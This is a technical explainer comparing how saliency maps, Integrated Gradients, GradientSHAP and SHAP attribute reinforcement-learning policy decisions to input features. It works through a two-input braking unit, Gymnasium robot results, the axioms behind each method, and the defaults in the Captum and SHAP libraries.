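# How SHAP, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and saliency maps disagree when explaining deep neural policies

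## What does an attribution say about a policy's decision?

A deep neural policy is a neural network that chooses an agent's actions based on what the agent observes. Most such networks are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts the network to collect more reward over time (the accumulated reward is the *return*). The trained network may work very well, but nobody can tell from its thousands of weights why a simulated robot bent its knee at a particular moment. Feature attribution is one way to address this problem. It gives each input a score for how much it mattered to a single decision. Saliency maps, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and SHAP are four of the best-known attribution methods, and they often produce different scores and rankings, and sometimes opposite signs, for the same decision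 by the same network.

### Policy networks, features and outputs

A *policy network* is a neural network that maps an agent's observed state to an action or to probabilities over actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) calls the first kind of policy deterministic and the second stochastic. For both kinds, the state is a list of numbers, and a *feature* is one entry in that list, such as a joint angle, a speed or a pixel.

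*Swimmer*, from Gymnasium, a collection of standard test environments, is a small example. Its simulated robot has three links in a chain, with a rotor at each of the two joints, and must move to the right through a pool as fast as it can. The network receives eight readings: the angle of the front tip, the angles of the two rotors, the velocity of the tip along each axis, and three angular velocities. It returns a torque for each rotor. These are continuous actions, since each torque can take any value between −1 and 1. In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024) trained agents on six continuous control tasks with between 8 and 27 readings each. The 27 readings belong to version 4 of Gymnasium's *Ant*, a four-legged robot with eight torques to set; version 5 has 105 readings for the same robot.

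An agent that plays an Atari game from the screen has far more features, which are pixels, typically from a stack of several frames. A single pixel means little by itself. The actions are also discrete, with the agent picking one from a short list of joystick moves. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes two common designs. A Deep Q-Network (DQN) outputs a Q-value for each action, which estimates the return the agent will collect if it takes that action now, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) instead trains a network that outputs the probability of each action, usually computed from raw scores called logits.

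### What an attribution is made of

Most of these networks return several numbers, and an attribution explains only one of them. This *explained output* may be a logit, an action probability, a Q-value or one dimension of a continuous action. An *attribution* is a list of scores, one per feature, for a single explained output in a single state. Swimmer has eight features and two torques, so it has sixteen scores at every time step. A feature's score can be quite different for each torque, so its importance depends on which torque is being explained. When Engelhardt and colleagues computed SHAP scores for their Swimmer agent, the sideways velocity of the tip had the largest effect of any feature on the first rotor's torque and hardly any effect on the second's.

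Most methods also compare the state with a reference state, called the *baseline*. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, base this on how people assign blame. When people blame a cause, they have in mind what would have happened without it, and the baseline represents that absence. For image classifiers, they suggest an all-black image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other common choices, including a vector of zeros, the average input, a random draw from the training data and a blurred copy of the image. It is hard to find an obviously neutral baseline for a robot. Eight zeros describe a Swimmer lying straight and still, which is a specific posture that may well require a specific torque.

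A user who doesn't trust any single reference can use many. These make up the *background data*, a set of states that a method uses as baselines or draws on to fill in the features it treats as absent. Engelhardt and colleagues collected theirs by running each trained agent for ten episodes, which gave about 10,000 states for each of the walking and swimming robots. They then reduced these to a manageable number by random sampling or clustering.

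*Completeness* means that the scores sum to the output at the state minus the output at the baseline. With background data, the average output over the background states replaces the baseline's output. If a Swimmer's first torque is 0.7 in the present state and averages 0.1 over the background data, the eight scores of a complete attribution sum to 0.6. This makes the scores easy to read as contributions to this difference, in the units of the action. But completeness constrains only the total. One method might give 0.6 to a single feature, while another might give 0.9 to that feature and −0.3 to its neighbour, and both would be complete.

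### Four methods, and several things called SHAP

In a sentence each, the methods work as follows.

- A saliency map scores a feature by the gradient of the explained output with respect to it, which is how steeply the output changes when that feature alone moves a little.
- Integrated Gradients (IG) averages this gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the state and multiplies the average by the feature's difference from the baseline.
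- GradientSHAP estimates the average of IG over many baselines by taking gradients at randomly chosen points.
- SHAP looks at how the network's expected output changes when a feature goes from unknown to known, and averages that change over every order in which the features could become known.

Saliency is the oldest of the four methods and needs only one backward pass through the network. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used it in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* to find the pixels that most influenced an image classifier's output. They plotted the size of the gradient without its sign, so their maps show which pixels the output is sensitive to, but not whether increasing a pixel's value would raise or lower it. Cheng and colleagues review early applications to game-playing agents, including 2016 work by Wang and colleagues, who took gradients of the network's outputs with respect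 to a stack of game frames.

The name "SHAP" (SHapley Additive exPlanations) causes confusion because people use it for a quantity, several algorithms and a piece of software. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name for the quantity. This is the Shapley value, a rule from 1950s game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, applied with features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. Calculating it exactly requires considering every subset of the features, so the paper also presents ways to estimate it. KernelSHAP treats the model as a black box, evaluates it with various subsets of features known, and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. DeepSHAP computes values for small components of the network and passes them back layer by layer, following an earlier method called DeepLIFT.

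GradientSHAP belongs to the family more loosely. SHAP's *API Reference* lists separate Kernel, Deep and Gradient explainers, along with others for decision trees and linear models, so a researcher who reports having "run SHAP" may have used any of them. According to the SHAP documentation, the Gradient explainer extends Integrated Gradients, whose values differ somewhat from SHAP values, and averages over background data to bring the two closer. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, has a version called GradientShap. Captum's claim that it approximates SHAP values assumes that the features are independent of one another and that their effects are additive. Both assumptions are doubtful for policies, since a walking robot's joint angles and speeds are correlated and a deep network rarely just adds up the effects of its inputs.

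Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the model's expected output given the known features, but KernelSHAP usually estimates that output by filling in the unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones. Engelhardt and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on their robots, and "SHAP" below means KernelSHAP unless another variant is named.

### Three questions behind one score

Anyone who sees a high score will be tempted to conclude that the feature "was important". That could mean at least three things.

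An attribution could mean that the action is sensitive to the feature, so that a slightly higher reading would have moved the output a lot. Saliency measures this sensitivity. Simonyan and colleagues describe a large gradient as the mark of a pixel that needs the least change to affect the output the most. The measure is strictly local. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input x, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is the saliency score. They count this as a defect of gradients, and it is one if the question is why the output is 1 when it could have been 0. Zero is still the right answer to what a small change would do, because moving x from 2 to 2.1 leaves the output unchanged.

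IG, GradientSHAP and SHAP all explain how a policy's output came to differ from a reference. If there is only one feature, IG gives it the whole difference. With two or more, the difference has to be divided among them, and there is more than one defensible way to do it. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed IG, take the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), so that the output rises from 0 to 1. IG credits x₁ with the whole rise, since x₁ is the smaller input and sets the minimum. The Shapley rule gives each input one half, since neither could have raised the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these two results "somewhat subjective".

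The division also depends on what the network does in states other than the one being explained. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a self-driving car at a junction, where a road sign shows the direction of the destination and the distance to it. They compare two policies that an onlooker at the junction could not tell apart, because both always turn right when they have the whole sign. Both choose at random when they have none of it, so the full sign raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1, and this increase of 0.5 is divided between the direction and the distance. Policy A uses only the direction, so the direction gets all of the increase. Policy B turns right if it has either the direction or the distance, so each gets 0.25.

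Finally, "important" could mean that the agent needs the feature to do well. This is probably what most people who deploy an agent care about, and it can differ completely from the other two meanings. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives the example of a junction where left and right both lie on a shortest route. The policy turns left if it observes a road sign and right if it does not. The sign correctly gets a large score for the decision, but it contributes nothing to performance because the journey is equally short without it. Finding out whether an agent needs a feature requires removing the feature, letting the agent act without it, and measuring the return. Scores for a Q-value can't replace this test, because they explain the return predicted for an agent that continues to see every feature.

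Engelhardt and colleagues tested this on their six tasks by fixing one reading at a time at its average value and comparing the remaining return with the reading's overall SHAP importance. For Swimmer the correlation was −0.91, so hiding a more important reading generally left less return. For Hopper, a one-legged robot that falls over easily, the correlation was −0.04, because hiding almost any reading made the robot fail, whatever its SHAP score. They then trained new Hopper agents with one reading missing, and most of these reached a return of around 3,000 or more, against about 3,660 with every reading available. "Needs" is therefore ambiguous, since the trained network depended on almost every reading, but new agents could usually learn the task with any one of them missing.

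### A braking unit

The differences are easiest to follow on a network small enough to work through by hand. Take a braking unit with two features, the closeness c of an obstacle and the speed s of the car, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Its output is a braking force:

f(c, s) = max(0, c + s − 1)

This is a single neuron of the most common type, a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its sum when that is positive and zero otherwise. It applies no braking until closeness and speed add up to more than 1, then brakes in proportion to the excess. The state to explain is (1, 0.5), where the obstacle is as close as the scale allows and the car is at half speed, so f = 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5.

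One can ask how much harder the unit would brake if either reading rose slightly, or why it brakes at 0.5 when it would not brake at all for a stationary car with a clear road ahead, at (0, 0). The second question is harder to answer because neither feature produces any braking alone, as f(1, 0) and f(0, 0.5) are both zero. We cannot tell from the formula whether the car needs both readings to drive safely, since that depends on the road and on what counts as good driving. We also cannot tell what would happen if the car actually sped up. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading attributions as causal effects, and this example illustrates the problem, because we can raise s in the formula while holding c fixed, but on a real road a faster car also closes the gap.

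Even here, with one neuron and two inputs, the four methods do not all rank closeness and speed in the same order.

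## How does each of the four methods compute its scores?

Saliency, Integrated Gradients (IG) and GradientSHAP all use gradients, whereas SHAP needs only the network's outputs. Deep-learning libraries already compute gradients to train a network, and they can extend the same backward pass to the input. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) covers saliency and IG with a single definition, in which both start from the gradient averaged over a set of states. For saliency, that set contains only the state being explained.

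In the formulas, x is the state, xᵢ is its i-th feature, x′ is the baseline, f is the output being explained, and M is the number of features.

### Saliency and gradient × input

The saliency score is simply the gradient:

saliencyᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Simonyan and colleagues motivated saliency maps by starting with linear classifiers. If a class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, the size of a pixel's weight is an obvious measure of its importance. A deep network has no such weights, but a linear function approximates its class score near any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the score at that image.

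Computing the scores takes a forward pass through the network on the state, then a backward pass from the output being explained to the features. The method needs no baseline and has no settings to tune. For Swimmer, one forward pass and one backward pass per torque give all sixteen scores.

Published saliency methods differ in which gradient they take and how they process it. Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient of the raw class score, before the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities. They then dropped the sign, kept only the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel, and averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored copies of the image. For an agent's Q-values, Chen and colleagues allow the gradient to be taken before or after the softmax, and the choice can change the scores. The Saliency class in the Captum library returns absolute values by default,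 so unlike IG and SHAP, it never gives negative scores, whatever the network does.

At (1, 0.5), the braking unit's closeness and speed sum to 1.5, which is above the threshold of 1, so the output rises one-for-one with either reading. The saliency scores for closeness and speed are therefore (1, 1). Every other state above the threshold gets the same scores, and every state below it gets (0, 0).

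These scores depend on the units of the features. If the unit received speed on a scale from 0 to 100 and divided it by 100 internally, it would brake as before, but the saliency of speed would fall from 1 to 0.01. A common remedy is *gradient × input*, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. This gives (1, 0.5) on either scale. However, these scores sum to 1.5, while the output is 0.5. They differ by 1 because the scores leave out the threshold (the "−1" in the formula), which belongs to neither feature and doesn't affect the gradient above the threshold.

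Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, compare plain gradients with gradient × input on a network trained with synthetic data. The outcome was X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄, plus noise. Across 1,000 test cases, the gradients for X₁, X₂ and X₄ stayed close to 1 whatever values those features took, because the outcome is equally sensitive to them everywhere. Gradient × input scores followed the features' values, so X₂, which averages 2, should get an average score of about 2. Koenen and Wright consider plain gradients unsuitable for measuring a feature's contribution to a prediction. They class gradient × input as a method whose baseline is fixed at zero rather than chosen by the user.

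### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues define IG as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the state, and the integral is the average gradient along the way. A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points, known as a Riemann sum:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

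For the braking unit, a baseline of (0, 0) represents a stationary car on a clear road. The line from this baseline to the state passes through the points (α, 0.5α), where closeness and speed add up to 1.5α. This sum exceeds the threshold of 1 only when α is greater than 2/3, so both gradients are 0 for the first two thirds of the line and 1 for the last third. Each gradient therefore averages 1/3. Multiplying these averages by the differences between the state and the baseline, 1 and 0.5, gives IG scores of (0.333, 0.167), which sum to the output of 0.5.

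A sum over too few points gets this wrong. With ten points, four lie above the threshold, so the average gradient is 0.4 and the scores are (0.4, 0.2), which sum to 0.6. With 20 points the total is 0.525. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the approximation within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with the difference in outputs, and adding points if the two don't match. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* uses 50 points by default and replaces the even spacing with the Gauss–Legendre rule, which chooses points and weights that make the sum very accurate for smooth functions. Sarpong and Commey point out that IG becomes gradient × input when it uses a baseline of zero and a single point at the state itself.

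If the baseline is instead (0.8, 0.2), a slow car close to an obstacle, closeness and speed add up to exactly 1, so any movement towards the state takes the unit over its braking threshold. The gradients are 1 along the whole line, and the IG scores are the differences between the state and the baseline, (0.2, 0.3). The output at this baseline is also zero, so the scores still add up to 0.5, but speed now ranks first because it is further from its baseline value.

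IG is complete because of the chain rule. A small step along the line changes the output by the sum, over the features, of each gradient times that feature's own small step. IG adds up each feature's terms separately, and together these totals equal the whole difference in output. The same is true of any other path from the baseline to the state, but the path can change each feature's score. Starting from (0, 0), one could raise closeness to 1 and then speed to 0.5. The unit produces no braking while closeness rises, so speed gets the whole 0.5. If speed rises first, closeness gets it all. Sundararajan and colleagues call methods that attribute along a path *path methods*, and they use a set of axioms to argue for the straight line.

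- *Sensitivity*: if the state and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ too, that feature gets a non-zero score. Plain gradients fail this wherever the output has flattened out.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, however different their weights. The layer-by-layer method DeepLIFT fails this.
- *Dummy*: a feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
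- *Linearity*: if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- *Completeness*: the scores have the right total.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping two features never changes the function, and they have equal values in the state and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

Every path method satisfies all of these except symmetry. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness together, and that IG is the only path method that also respects symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other papers have since found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims, and supplies four replacements, each of which singles out IG within a class of attribution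 methods. One combines linearity, completeness and dummy with a condition called symmetric monotonicity. The paper also shows that the kinks in ReLU networks do not cause a problem for IG, which gives such a network the same scores that it gives to approximations built with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU.

These results make IG a natural choice, but not the only reasonable one. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over several paths can satisfy the same axioms. Their example averages over all paths that change one feature at a time from its baseline value to its value in the state, which gives the Shapley value for a single baseline.

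### Shapley values

Calculating Shapley values starts with a *coalition value* v(S), the network's expected output when only the features in the coalition S are known. A policy network needs a value for every input, so the unknown features have to be filled in. Lundberg and Lee's definition draws their values from states that match the known features (*conditional fill-in*), while KernelSHAP usually draws them from the background data regardless of the known features (*marginal fill-in*). A further simplification assumes the network is linear, replaces each unknown feature with its average and runs the network once.

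The Shapley value of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that leave out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is how much the expected output changes when the network learns feature i on top of those in S. The first is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all M features arrive in random order.

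With two features there are only two orders. Take the braking unit with the single baseline (0, 0):

- v(nothing) = f(0, 0) = 0
- v(closeness) = f(1, 0) = 0
- v(speed) = f(0, 0.5) = 0
- v(both) = f(1, 0.5) = 0.5

Adding closeness first leaves the output unchanged, and adding speed then raises it by 0.5. In the reverse order, closeness adds the 0.5. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley values of (0.25, 0.25), whereas IG gave closeness twice as much as speed. With the baseline (0.8, 0.2), adding only closeness gives f(1, 0.2) = 0.2 and adding only speed gives f(0.8, 0.5) = 0.3. Each feature adds the same amount in either order, so the Shapley values are (0.2, 0.3), which match the IG scores.

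Shapley's 1953 result is also a uniqueness theorem. His rule is the only one that divides the whole payoff, gives nothing to a player who never changes it, treats interchangeable players equally, and gives scores that add up across games. The symmetry requirement resembles IG's but applies in different cases. With the baseline (0, 0), closeness and speed are interchangeable players because neither changes the payoff alone, so the Shapley rule must give them equal scores. IG's symmetry axiom doesn't apply here because the two readings have different values in the state, 1 and 0.5.

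Lundberg and Lee restate the theorem for models, using three properties. *Local accuracy* is the same as completeness. *Missingness* means that a feature absent from the input gets a score of zero. *Consistency* means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition, the feature's score must not fall. They conclude that any additive attribution method not based on Shapley values violates local accuracy or consistency.

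IG is complete, so it must lack consistency, as a second unit shows. Suppose the braking force were the product c × s. With the baseline (0, 0), the product has the same four coalition values as the original unit: 0, 0, 0 and 0.5. Consistency therefore requires the same scores for both units, and the Shapley values are (0.25, 0.25) for each. IG gives (0.25, 0.25) for the product but (0.333, 0.167) for the original, because the two units behave differently between the baseline and the state. This counts against IG only if one thinks that behaviour between those points should not matter.

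Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with people's own judgments. They told 52 participants about three men who earn money according to the best score any of them achieves. The men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so they earn $5, which the participants had to divide among them. The Shapley rule gives them $3, $2 and $0. In this task and a similar one about symptoms, the participants' answers matched SHAP much more closely than the other methods tested. IG was not tested, but from a baseline of zero it would give the first man all $5. Using these answers as evidence assumes that a good explanation is one people would give themselves. That is reasonable for dividing money, but it is less clear that it applies to torques.

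### KernelSHAP

The Shapley formula requires the value of every coalition of features, and M features form 2ᴹ coalitions. Swimmer's eight readings form 256, while the 27 readings in version 4 of Ant form about 134 million. KernelSHAP therefore evaluates only a sample of coalitions. It is based on LIME, an earlier method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the network's outputs for altered versions of the input. Lundberg and Lee showed that this fit returns Shapley values with one particular set of weights, but not with LIME's own.

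1. Draw a number of coalitions.
2. For each one, keep the known features at their values in the state, fill in the others from each background state in turn, run the network, and average the outputs. This estimates v(S).
3. Give each coalition the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|)], where C(M, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts v(S) as a constant plus one coefficient for each known feature, minimising the weighted squared error. The coefficients are the scores.

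The weights are largest for coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. With eight features, a coalition of one or seven gets a weight of 0.125, which is 20 times the 0.00625 that a coalition of four gets. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so the fit has to match both exactly and the scores are always complete.

The completeness check is much less useful for KernelSHAP than for IG. If IG uses too few points, its total will usually be off, whereas KernelSHAP's total is right even when a small sample of coalitions has left the individual scores badly wrong.

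For the braking unit, suppose the background data consist of both baselines, (0, 0) and (0.8, 0.2). Step 2 averages the outputs over the two, which gives v(nothing) = 0, v(closeness) = 0.1, v(speed) = 0.15 and v(both) = 0.5. The fit must match the first and last values, so the constant is 0 and the coefficients sum to 0.5. Matching the middle two values as well would require coefficients of 0.1 and 0.15, but these sum to only 0.25. Since the two coalitions have equal weights, the least-squares solution adds half of the missing 0.25 to each coefficient. The scores are (0.225, 0.275), which are exactly the Shapley values.

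The simplification that treats the network as linear replaces the two baselines with their average, (0.4, 0.1). The scores would then be (0.3, 0.2), reversing this ranking.

The SHAP library's KernelExplainer uses marginal fill-in and by default draws 2M + 2,048 coalitions, enough to cover every coalition for Swimmer. Since version 0.47.0, it also keeps only the top ten features before the final fit when the input is larger than that, unless the user changes the l1_reg setting. A 27-reading Ant would then have at least 17 scores of zero for every torque, even if the policy used all 27 readings.

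DeepSHAP divides the Shapley values of each component by the component's input differences, then chains the resulting multipliers backwards as if they were gradients. The method is fast and samples no coalitions, but it only approximates the Shapley values of the whole network because the chaining treats each component as linear.

### GradientSHAP

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) introduced GradientSHAP, which they called *expected gradients*, in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. They wanted to use attributions during training, for example to penalise an image classifier whose attribution scores change sharply between neighbouring pixels. IG was too slow for this because it can need hundreds of extra gradient calculations at every training step. It also requires a single baseline, and if that baseline is an all-black image, black pixels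 can never receive credit. Averaging IG over many baselines solves this problem but makes the method even slower.

Their solution was to write the average over baselines and the average along each line as one:

GradientSHAPᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

The expectation E is over baselines x′ drawn from the background data and values of α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each draw works like this:

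1. Pick a baseline at random from the background data.
2. Pick a random point on the straight line from that baseline to the state.
3. Compute the gradient at that point.
4. Multiply it, feature by feature, by the difference between the state and the baseline.

Each score is the average over all the draws. Erion and colleagues found that one draw per example was enough for training, because the errors average out over many training steps. Explaining a single decision takes more draws, because there are no later steps to average out the errors.

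With the two baselines above, a draw for the braking unit has three possible results. Half of the draws use the baseline (0.8, 0.2) and give (0.2, 0.3), wherever the point falls. One third use the baseline (0, 0) and a point below the threshold, where the gradients are zero, so they give (0, 0). The remaining sixth use the baseline (0, 0) and a point above the threshold, and give (1, 0.5). Over many draws, the results average to (0.267, 0.233), which is also the average of the two IG results.

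KernelSHAP gave (0.225, 0.275) for the same unit, state and background data. Both sets of scores sum to 0.5, but GradientSHAP ranks closeness first and KernelSHAP ranks speed first. More draws will not remove this disagreement, because GradientSHAP converges to the average of IG over the baselines, which does not always equal the Shapley value.

Sarpong and Commey describe GradientSHAP as an estimator of the expected Shapley value, but the braking unit is a counterexample. Captum's *attribution algorithms* page more carefully lists conditions for the approximation, including that the explanation model is linear between the state and the baselines. The braking unit is linear between the state and (0.8, 0.2), the baseline for which IG and the Shapley rule agreed, but not between the state and (0, 0), because that line crosses the threshold.

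The two common implementations follow the same four steps, but by default Captum's GradientShap takes five draws for each state and SHAP's GradientExplainer takes 200. With five draws, about 40% of runs on the braking unit would miss the (1, 0.5) result and so fail to rank closeness first. Captum can also skip step 4 through its multiply_by_inputs option. The output is then an average gradient, which measures sensitivity, as saliency does, and is not complete.

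Both libraries can add random noise to the state, an idea taken from SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an input. Captum's documentation describes this noise as part of the algorithm, but its standard deviation is zero by default, so a default run adds none. If the user turns it on, each draw uses a noisy copy of the state in steps 2 and 4, and the scores then explain the average output over these copies, which may differ from the output at the state itself. Noise is also off by default in the SHAP library, and SHAP's *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet* shows how to switch it on with the local_smoothing setting. Two papers that report "GradientSHAP" may therefore have used different numbers of draws and different amounts of noise, so it helps if they state both.

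### Requirements and cost

Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists the number of network passes each of its methods needs. The exact Shapley value needs the most. Captum computes it by going through every order of the features and adding them one at a time, which takes M × M! forward passes per state for M features. For Swimmer that would be 322,560 passes with one baseline, although there are only 256 different coalitions. KernelSHAP evaluates each coalition it draws once for every background state, so its number of passes grows with both the number of coalitions and the size of the background data. For GradientSHAP, the number of passes depends only on the number of draws, however large the background data are.

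The table gives the requirements for explaining one output in one state. A "full pass" is one forward and one backward pass.

| Method | What it needs | Complete? | Cost in network passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Gradients | No | 1 full pass |
| Gradient × input | Gradients; the baseline is implicitly zero | Not in general | 1 full pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients, one baseline, a number of points | Yes, apart from the error of the sum | 1 full pass per point; usually 20 to 300, and 50 by default in Captum |
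| SHAP (KernelSHAP) | Outputs only, background data, a number of coalitions | Yes, because the fit enforces it | 1 forward pass per coalition and background state; 2M + 2,048 coalitions by default |
| GradientSHAP | Gradients, background data, a number of draws | Only as the number of draws grows | 1 full pass per draw; by default 5 in Captum and 200 in the SHAP library |

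## When must the methods agree, and when must they differ?

For the braking unit, with the same network and state, IG and Shapley values matched when the baseline was (0.8, 0.2) and differed when it was (0, 0). Whether they agree depends on the shape of the function between the baseline and the state. For some shapes, it can be proved algebraically that the methods agree.

The comparisons below use the same explained output and a single baseline x′ for both methods, with marginal fill-in for SHAP unless stated otherwise. Replacing the single baseline with background data only averages the attributions over baselines, so an identity that holds for each baseline also holds for KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP, apart from sampling error.

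### Linear networks

IG, SHAP and gradient × (input − baseline) give the same scores for a linear network, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_M x_M + b. The gradient is the same everywhere, so IG and gradient × (input − baseline) both give feature i the score wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where x′ᵢ is the feature's baseline value. Changing the feature from x′ᵢ to xᵢ changes the output by this same amount whatever values the other features have, so the score is also the Shapley value. With background data instead of a single baseline, the feature's mean over that data replaces x′ᵢ.

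Saliency returns only the weight wᵢ, so it can rank the inputs differently from the other three methods. Suppose a linear policy sets a torque to 0.5 × angle + 0.1 × velocity, and the current angle is 0.2 and the velocity is 3. The saliency scores are (0.5, 0.1), which rank the angle first. With a baseline of zero, the other three methods give (0.1, 0.3), which rank the velocity first.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used the linear identity as a sanity check. They trained a logistic regression to classify film reviews from features extracted from a language model, and explained its log-odds, which are linear in the features. IG, gradient × (input − baseline) and SHAP ranked the features identically. All three reduce to the same calculation on a linear model, so their agreement is no extra evidence for the scores.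 The rankings differed only on a small nonlinear network.

Researchers disagree about which scores are right even for a linear model. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, propose that an explanation of a linear model should recover the model itself. Gradients pass this test, while IG and KernelSHAP fail it because they return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Koenen and Wright instead argue that an ideal method's scores should be proportional to weight times value. One needs the weights to predict the output in other states and the products to divide the current state's output among the features.

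Conditional fill-in can break the identity even here. Suppose a torque depends only on velocity, but the angle and velocity each determine the other in the background data. The angle then gets half the credit even though its weight is zero. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) give a similar example in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* and count it as a violation of the dummy axiom. Marginal and conditional fill-in give the same scores when the features are independent.

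### Additive functions and products

A function is additive if it is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_M(x_M). Changing feature i from its baseline value x′ᵢ to xᵢ adds fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ) to the output, whatever order the features change in, so this difference is the feature's Shapley value. IG gives the same value because it integrates the slope of fᵢ from x′ᵢ to xᵢ. Gradient × (input − baseline) uses only the slope at the current state, so it can give a different value when fᵢ is curved. For f(x) = x² at x = 1 with a baseline of 0, it gives 2, while IG and the Shapley value both give 1.

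*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that IG and Shapley values also coincide for a product of distinct features, such as x₁x₂x₃. Both methods are linear in the function they explain, so the result extends to sums of such products and functions of single features. It covers 2x₁ + x₂³ + x₁x₂ + 5x₁x₂x₃, for example, but not x₁x₂², because x₂ appears twice in the product.

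Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) show in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* that the two methods also agree for products that apply the same function to every feature, such as x₁²x₂² or exp(x₁)exp(x₂), if each feature is rescaled to run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the state. They describe these functions as "still quite special", since swapping the features in such a product leaves it unchanged, a symmetry that nothing in training would give a policy.

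These results limit what we can conclude from simulations on additive data. Koenen and Wright found that, except for plain gradients, most of the disagreement between methods came from their different baselines. But their simulated outcomes contained no interactions between features, and IG and Shapley values must agree on additive functions when they use the same baseline. When a policy's features interact, the methods can also disagree for other reasons.

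Feng and colleagues tested how closely the identity holds for trained networks. They fitted ReLU networks to 10,000 noisy samples of an additive function of five features, then compared the two methods at 100 points. The scores differed slightly because a fitted network is only approximately additive. For a second function, which had several kinds of interaction, the gaps between the methods were not much larger for the fitted network than for the function itself. They concluded that users could choose whichever method was more convenient. However, each feature lay between −1 and 2, with its baseline at the midpoint, so no feature was more than 1.5 from its baseline. The results are weak evidence about a policy with dozens of interacting readings, some of them far from the baseline.

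### The corners and the diagonal

The baseline and the state are opposite corners of a box with one dimension per feature. At each corner, every feature has either its baseline value or its value in the state, so there is one corner for each coalition. Hama and colleagues point out that Shapley values depend only on the function's values at the corners, while IG depends only on how the function behaves along the diagonal from the baseline to the state.

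The game theorist Guillermo Owen connected the two in 1972 with the *multilinear extension*, which fills in the box from its corners:

ṽ(z) = Σ_S v(S) × Π zᵢ (for i in S) × Π (1 − zᵢ) (for i not in S)

Each zᵢ runs from 0 to 1 and can be read as the probability that feature i is known, independently of the others. The extension ṽ(z) is then the expected coalition value. The Shapley value of feature i is

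φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂ṽ(t, …, t)/∂zᵢ dt

which is IG applied to ṽ, with a baseline of all zeros and a state of all ones.

We can see why this works by giving each feature a random arrival time between 0 and 1, which puts the features in a random order. If feature i arrives at time t, each other feature has already arrived with probability t. The derivative in the formula is the average change in the coalition value when feature i joins at that time. Averaging over t gives every order equal weight, as the Shapley value requires.

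*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) notes that ṽ is the only multilinear polynomial that matches all the coalition values. If a network is multilinear inside the box, it equals ṽ there, so IG must equal the Shapley values. Otherwise, any difference between the two comes from how the network departs from ṽ between the box's corners.

With the baseline (0, 0), the braking unit's multilinear extension is 0.5z₁z₂, which is the product c × s in the original features. This is why IG applied to that product gave the unit's Shapley values.

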